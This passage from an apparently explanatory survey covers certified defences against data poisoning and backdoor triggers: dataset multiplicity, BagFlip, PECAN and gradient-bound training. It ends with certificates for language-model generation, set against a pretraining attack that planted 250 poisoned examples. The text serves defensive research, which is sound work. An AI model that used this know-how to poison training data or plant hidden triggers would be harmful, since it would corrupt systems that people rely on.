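The exact method works only with the closed-form solution, and many developers train with gradient descent instead. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) later used abstract interpretation to run gradient descent for linear models on all possible datasets at once, but its bounds are approximate. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) combines label flips with a fairness condition, which requires the prediction to also stay the same for similar individuals.

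Meyer and colleagues also warn of "fairwashing", in which a company presents a robustness certificate as proof that a badly conceived model is trustworthy.

### Many plausible datasets

*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) broadened the question from bias to any uncertainty about the data. Slightly different measurements or decisions could have produced many other datasets, each of which might lead to a different prediction.

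Their example is a company that uses current salaries to set pay for new employees. If the company may have underpaid each woman by up to $10,000, the model's offer to one new employee could be between $68,000 and $83,000. But one could equally assume that the company overpaid the men, which gives a different set of datasets and possibly a different range. The researchers advise consulting experts on the subject, but say that any choice is still a value judgement.

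They applied the exact regression method to US mortgage applications and found that 38.7% of predictions could change if 1% of the labels were wrong. In income data from five states, predictions for men were more robust than those for women in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

Narrower assumptions again made a large difference. When any 12% of the labels in the income data could be wrong, no prediction was robust. When only Black people recorded as low earners could have wrong labels, more than 95% of predictions were robust, mainly because the data contains so few Black people. Most of the gain was in predictions for White people, so the high rate is weak reassurance for Black people.

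A worst-case analysis counts a prediction as fragile even if only one very unlikely set of errors would change it. Meyer and colleagues suggest measuring what proportion of reasonable datasets would change the prediction, and consider this more promising than exact solutions for more complicated models. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) takes a related approach, treating the training labels as one random draw among many. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) resampled the training data for several datasets and types of model, and in nearly all cases found more conflicting predictions than when the data stayed fixed.

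When a person's prediction is fragile, the 2023 paper's options include abstaining, giving the person the most favourable plausible outcome, and choosing at random. Meyer, now at Carleton College, worked with Kim and colleagues on *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), which surveyed 358 US adults about cases where two equally good models disagree. Learning of the disagreement did not lower respondents' overall fairness ratings, but they had firm views on how to resolve it. They picked a human decision-maker in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, and a random choice in only 27.9%. On the Wisconsin income data, with 1% of labels in doubt, following that preference would send about half of all cases to a human.

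## BagFlip and PECAN: certificates from the votes of many models

Antidote and Antidote-P analyse a learning algorithm that people already use. They need a separate bound for every step of the learner, which limits them to decision trees. BagFlip and PECAN instead build a new learner around an existing one. The new learner trains hundreds or thousands of models on different parts of the data and lets them vote. The proof only has to bound how many votes an attacker can change, without following the training of any single model, so the models can be neural networks. However, the user has to train many models, and the resulting classifier is usually less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

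### How BagFlip makes a prediction

BagFlip appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It works on features with a fixed set of values, so for MNIST every pixel is either black or white. To classify an input x, BagFlip does the following:

1. It draws k training examples at random, with replacement. These form a "bag".
2. It keeps each feature of each example in the bag with probability ρ, and otherwise changes it to another value at random. It treats the labels in the same way if the attacker may have changed labels, and the features of x if the attacker may have added a trigger.
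3. It trains a model on the noisy bag and uses it to classify x.
4. It repeats this about 1,000 times and predicts the class with the most votes.

BagFlip-0.8 is the version with ρ = 0.8, which changes a fifth of the features.

Bagging limits how many poisoned examples each model is trained on. A bag for MNIST holds 100 of the 60,000 training images. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a bag contains one of them on average, and about 37% of bags contain none. Other researchers had already used bagging alone as a certified defence. But since an attacker could put anything in a poisoned example, their proof has to assume that the attacker controls the vote of every model whose bag contains one. The proof therefore needs more than half of the bags to be clean, and this fails when about 0.7% of the images are poisoned.

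The noise makes some of those bags usable again. If the attacker changed one pixel of an image, random flips can turn the original and poisoned versions into the same noisy image, so a model trained on that noisy image may well have come from clean data. Noise on the test input hides a trigger in the same way, which bagging alone cannot do.

### The worst case for a vote

The proof requires calculating how far the winning class's share of the vote could fall. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible outcomes, whose probabilities match those for a dataset of two one-pixel images. Each bag holds one image, ρ is 0.8, and the attacker has changed the pixel in the second image.

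| Outcome | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| First image, pixel kept | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First image, pixel flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second image, showing its original value | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second image, showing the other value | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a class wins 95% of the vote on clean data. In the worst case, its votes come mainly from outcomes that poisoning makes less likely. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows how to find this case by assigning votes first to the outcomes whose probability falls by the largest proportion, and continuing in that order until all 95% are assigned.

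The third outcome takes 0.4 of the 0.95 but contributes only 0.1 after poisoning. The first two take 0.5 and still contribute 0.5. The last 0.05 goes to the fourth outcome, which poisoning makes four times as likely, so it contributes 0.2. These contributions add up to 0.8, so the class keeps at least 80% of the vote whatever learning algorithm produced the models, and the prediction cannot change.

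With real data, the number of outcomes is exponential in the number of features, d. Zhang and colleagues group outcomes that have the same ratio between the two probabilities, so the number of groups grows with k²d. To speed up the computation further, they leave out some groups and assume that every vote in them is lost. In the example above, leaving out the fourth outcome reduces the 0.95 to 0.85. Of this, 0.4 contributes 0.1 and the remaining 0.45 contributes 0.45, so the guarantee drops from 0.8 to 0.55, which is still a majority.

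The loss is much smaller in practice, because BagFlip ignores only bags with unusually many poisoned examples. For bags of 150 examples, when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, ignoring bags with more than six poisoned examples lowers the bound by at most about 0.00001 and makes the computation roughly 625 times faster.

Unlike Antidote's certificates, BagFlip's are probabilistic. The bound applies to the vote share over all possible noisy bags, which BagFlip can only estimate from 1,000 models. It uses a cautiously low estimate, so its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. That confidence covers a fixed number of predictions, after which the user has to train a new set of models.

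### What BagFlip can certify

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for a trigger-less attack that changes one pixel in each poisoned image.

| Images poisoned | Bagging alone | BagFlip-0.9 | BagFlip-0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |

More noise lowers accuracy on clean data but allows certificates for heavier poisoning. However, an attacker limited to one pixel per image is very weak, and the advantage disappears as the limit rises. Once the attacker can change eight pixels, BagFlip-0.8 does about as badly as if the attacker could replace the whole image. When the attacker can replace whole images and poisons 0.4% of them, bagging alone reaches 77.6% and BagFlip-0.8 only 60.6%.

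The noise did help against arbitrary changes on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples. With 0.2% of them poisoned, BagFlip-0.95 reached 30.4%. Bagging reached 0%, or 14.7% with a smaller bag size that brought its clean accuracy close to BagFlip's.

For backdoor attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with two earlier certified defences that add noise to the whole training set instead of to small bags. One of them, FeatFlip, flips features and labels at random, as BagFlip does. It would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST dataset, so its developers trained it on only 100 images of ones and sevens. FeatFlip certified 36% of test images with no poisoning and none with 0.5% poisoning. BagFlip-0.95, trained on all 13,007 ones and sevens, certified 81% and 60% at the same poisoning levels. The comparison is uneven because the training sets differ, but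 FeatFlip's memory needs rule out a fairer one.

On MNIST zeros and ones, with 1.5% of the images poisoned and a one-pixel trigger, BagFlip-0.8 had a certified accuracy of 96.5%, while RAB, which adds Gaussian noise, had a certified accuracy of zero. On two of the ten CIFAR10 classes, BagFlip-0.7 had a certified accuracy of 34.6% with 0.1% of the images poisoned, while RAB had no certified accuracy even without poisoning.

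BagFlip fails against backdoors on harder data. With all ten CIFAR10 classes, its certified accuracy is zero even when nothing is poisoned, and on EMBER its certified radii are almost zero. These datasets tolerate flipping only about 5% of features, compared with 20% for MNIST, and under BagFlip's bound, less noise means a class needs a larger share of the vote for a certificate. For a trigger that changes a single two-valued feature, with no training data poisoned, the required share is 87.5% at 20% noise and more than 97% at 5% noise.

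Training the 1,000 MNIST models takes about 16 hours on one GPU. Computing the certified radius for every possible vote count takes another two hours with the faster bound and 85 hours without it. Bagging alone takes 16 seconds for this step.

Rose and Oprea (2026) generalise BagFlip and remove some of its restrictions in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on the size of the changes to features, labels and the test input. Their method gives exactly BagFlip's certificates in the cases BagFlip covers, and it also handles small changes spread over many pixels. Noise again helps only when the changes are small. On MNIST, it increases the certified radius substantially when the total change to an image is no larger than turning one black pixel white. For a change equivalent to four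 such pixels, the result is almost the same as for bagging alone. The method also needs no less computation, as Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR10.

### PECAN: separate the data and count the votes

Zhang and colleagues designed PECAN to avoid both the noise and the retraining. The preprint names no conference or journal.

PECAN uses a fixed hash function to assign each training example to one of n separate parts, and trains one network on each part. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part, so r such changes can affect at most r networks. This step comes from deep partition aggregation (DPA), an earlier certified defence against trigger-less attacks.

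To deal with triggers, PECAN checks each network separately, using an existing method for certifying networks against altered inputs. This is usually CROWN-IBP, which calculates the range of outputs a network could produce under any permitted change to x. If the network's answer stays the same across that range, its vote counts as certified. Otherwise the network abstains. Antidote uses the same kind of reasoning, but applies it to the training process rather than to a trained network.

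Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning class, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. The certified radius is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the number being halved is negative, PECAN gives no certificate.

Suppose 70 of 100 networks have certified votes for "malware", 10 have certified votes for "harmless" and 20 abstain. If "malware" wins ties, the radius is (70 − 10 − 20)/2 = 20. In the worst case, a trigger makes all 20 abstaining networks vote "harmless", and the poison switches another 20 votes from "malware" to "harmless". "Malware" still wins the resulting 50–50 tie, but it could lose if the poison switched 21 votes. Modifying an example counts as deleting one and adding another, so a radius of 20 covers only 10 modified examples.

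The certificate is deterministic and takes almost no time to compute, and the user can reuse the same networks for any number of predictions. Training 3,000 networks for MNIST took 10.5 hours on one GPU. But each network learned from only about 20 images, which limits its accuracy.

Using fewer parts gives each network more data but lowers the largest possible radius. With 400 networks on EMBER, the radius can't exceed 200, which corresponds to 100 modified programs out of 600,000. Zhang and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy for PECAN than for BagFlip on CIFAR10 and EMBER against one-feature backdoors, but only for poisoning in the hundredths of a percent.

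On MNIST, which method does better depends on the type of network. When both methods used simple fully connected networks, PECAN with 3,000 parts did better at every amount of poisoning. When BagFlip used the convolutional networks from its original paper, PECAN did better only up to 0.63% poisoning. From 0.98% to 1.63%, BagFlip could still certify some images, while PECAN could certify none.

### PECAN against real attacks

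Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN on data they had actually poisoned. In the malware experiment, they used an attack that picks out the features a detector relies on most. They poisoned 0.1% of EMBER's training set and changed up to three features per program. The first three columns of figures below are for malware carrying the trigger, and the last is for a clean test set.

| Defence | Wrong | Right | Abstained | Right on clean data |
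|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest (filters out unusual examples) | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| DPA (covers poisoning only) | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP (covers triggers only) | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| FPA (splits up the features) | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |

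The paper calls the first column the attack success rate and reports that PECAN cut it from 67.2% to 2.2%. The attack stayed within the limits of PECAN's certificates, so it cannot have caused the remaining errors.

Most of the reduction comes from abstaining. PECAN gave no answer for 68% of the malware with triggers and 56% of the clean test set, which would be hard to accept in an antivirus product unless another system handled those cases. When PECAN had to answer every time, its error rate on the malware rose to 25.5%. This was slightly lower than Isolation Forest's error rate, but Isolation Forest was more accurate on clean data.

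FPA did better than PECAN on this attack. It gives each model a different subset of the features, so a small fixed trigger affects only a few models. It fails on images, where each model gets too few pixels to classify the image, and it does not cover attackers who add or remove training examples.

In the image experiments, the team poisoned 0.2% of the training set with visible patches. PECAN cut the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 0.9% on two classes of CIFAR10 and from 84.9% to 0.5% on MNIST. It abstained on 77% of the CIFAR10 images with triggers and 19% of the MNIST ones. DPA gave exactly the same results on MNIST, so PECAN's extra check for triggers made no difference there.

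PECAN's largest networks, used in the patch experiments, were about the size of ResNet-50, an image classifier with roughly 25 million parameters. PECAN is hard to scale to larger datasets mainly because it has to check each network. With a more precise certifier than CROWN-IBP, checking one TinyImageNet image against 100 networks takes 42 minutes.

### Bounding neural network training itself

Other researchers have returned to Antidote's approach and tried to analyse the training of a single network. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit, θ_L and θ_U, for every parameter of the network. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, each based on the average gradient over a batch of examples. At each step, the method computes a range [g_L, g_U] for that average. The range allows for up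 to n poisoned examples in the current batch, and for any effect that earlier poison may have had on the parameters. The limits then become

θ_L − αg_U and θ_U − αg_L,

where α is the step size. The gap between the limits can only stay the same or grow, because g_U is never smaller than g_L. After training, the method certifies an input if every network within the limits would give the same answer.

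This takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces one normal model. But the bounds assume the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real dataset could cause. To get useful certificates, developers often have to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting where their method beat DPA, though DPA needed 3,000 models.

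Their networks were small. One that predicts household electricity use had a single layer of 50 neurons. The one for retinal scans had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and they assumed that poison could affect only the fine-tuning of its last part. They made a similar assumption for a network that steers a car. In the retinal experiment, about 20% of the scans of one disease in each batch had to be mislabelled for the guaranteed accuracy to fall to that of the model before fine-tuning.

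*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to proofs about privacy and the removal of people's data, and added a slower way to compute tighter bounds. It describes related work from 2024 by Lorenz and colleagues, which assumes small changes to every training example. The more exact version of Lorenz and colleagues' method covers only one training step at a time.

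All of these methods assume that the attacker chooses the poison before training starts. But when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback, attackers can watch how the model responds and adjust their poison. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed certificates that bound the damage such an attacker can do, and used them to design more robust learning algorithms.

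Researchers have also begun to certify text generation, where an attacker may want a particular harmful output and not just a different label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) introduces two kinds of certificate. A stability certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change any token (a word or part of a word) in the output, and a validity certificate gives the number needed to produce a specific harmful output. The paper certifies an agent's use of software tools with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In another experiment, more than 90% of validity certificates held against nine poisoned examples, for outputs of at least 20 tokens. The training sets and attacks differ, but a guarantee against nine poisoned examples would not cover an attacker who can plant 250, as Souly and colleagues did in their pretraining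 experiments.
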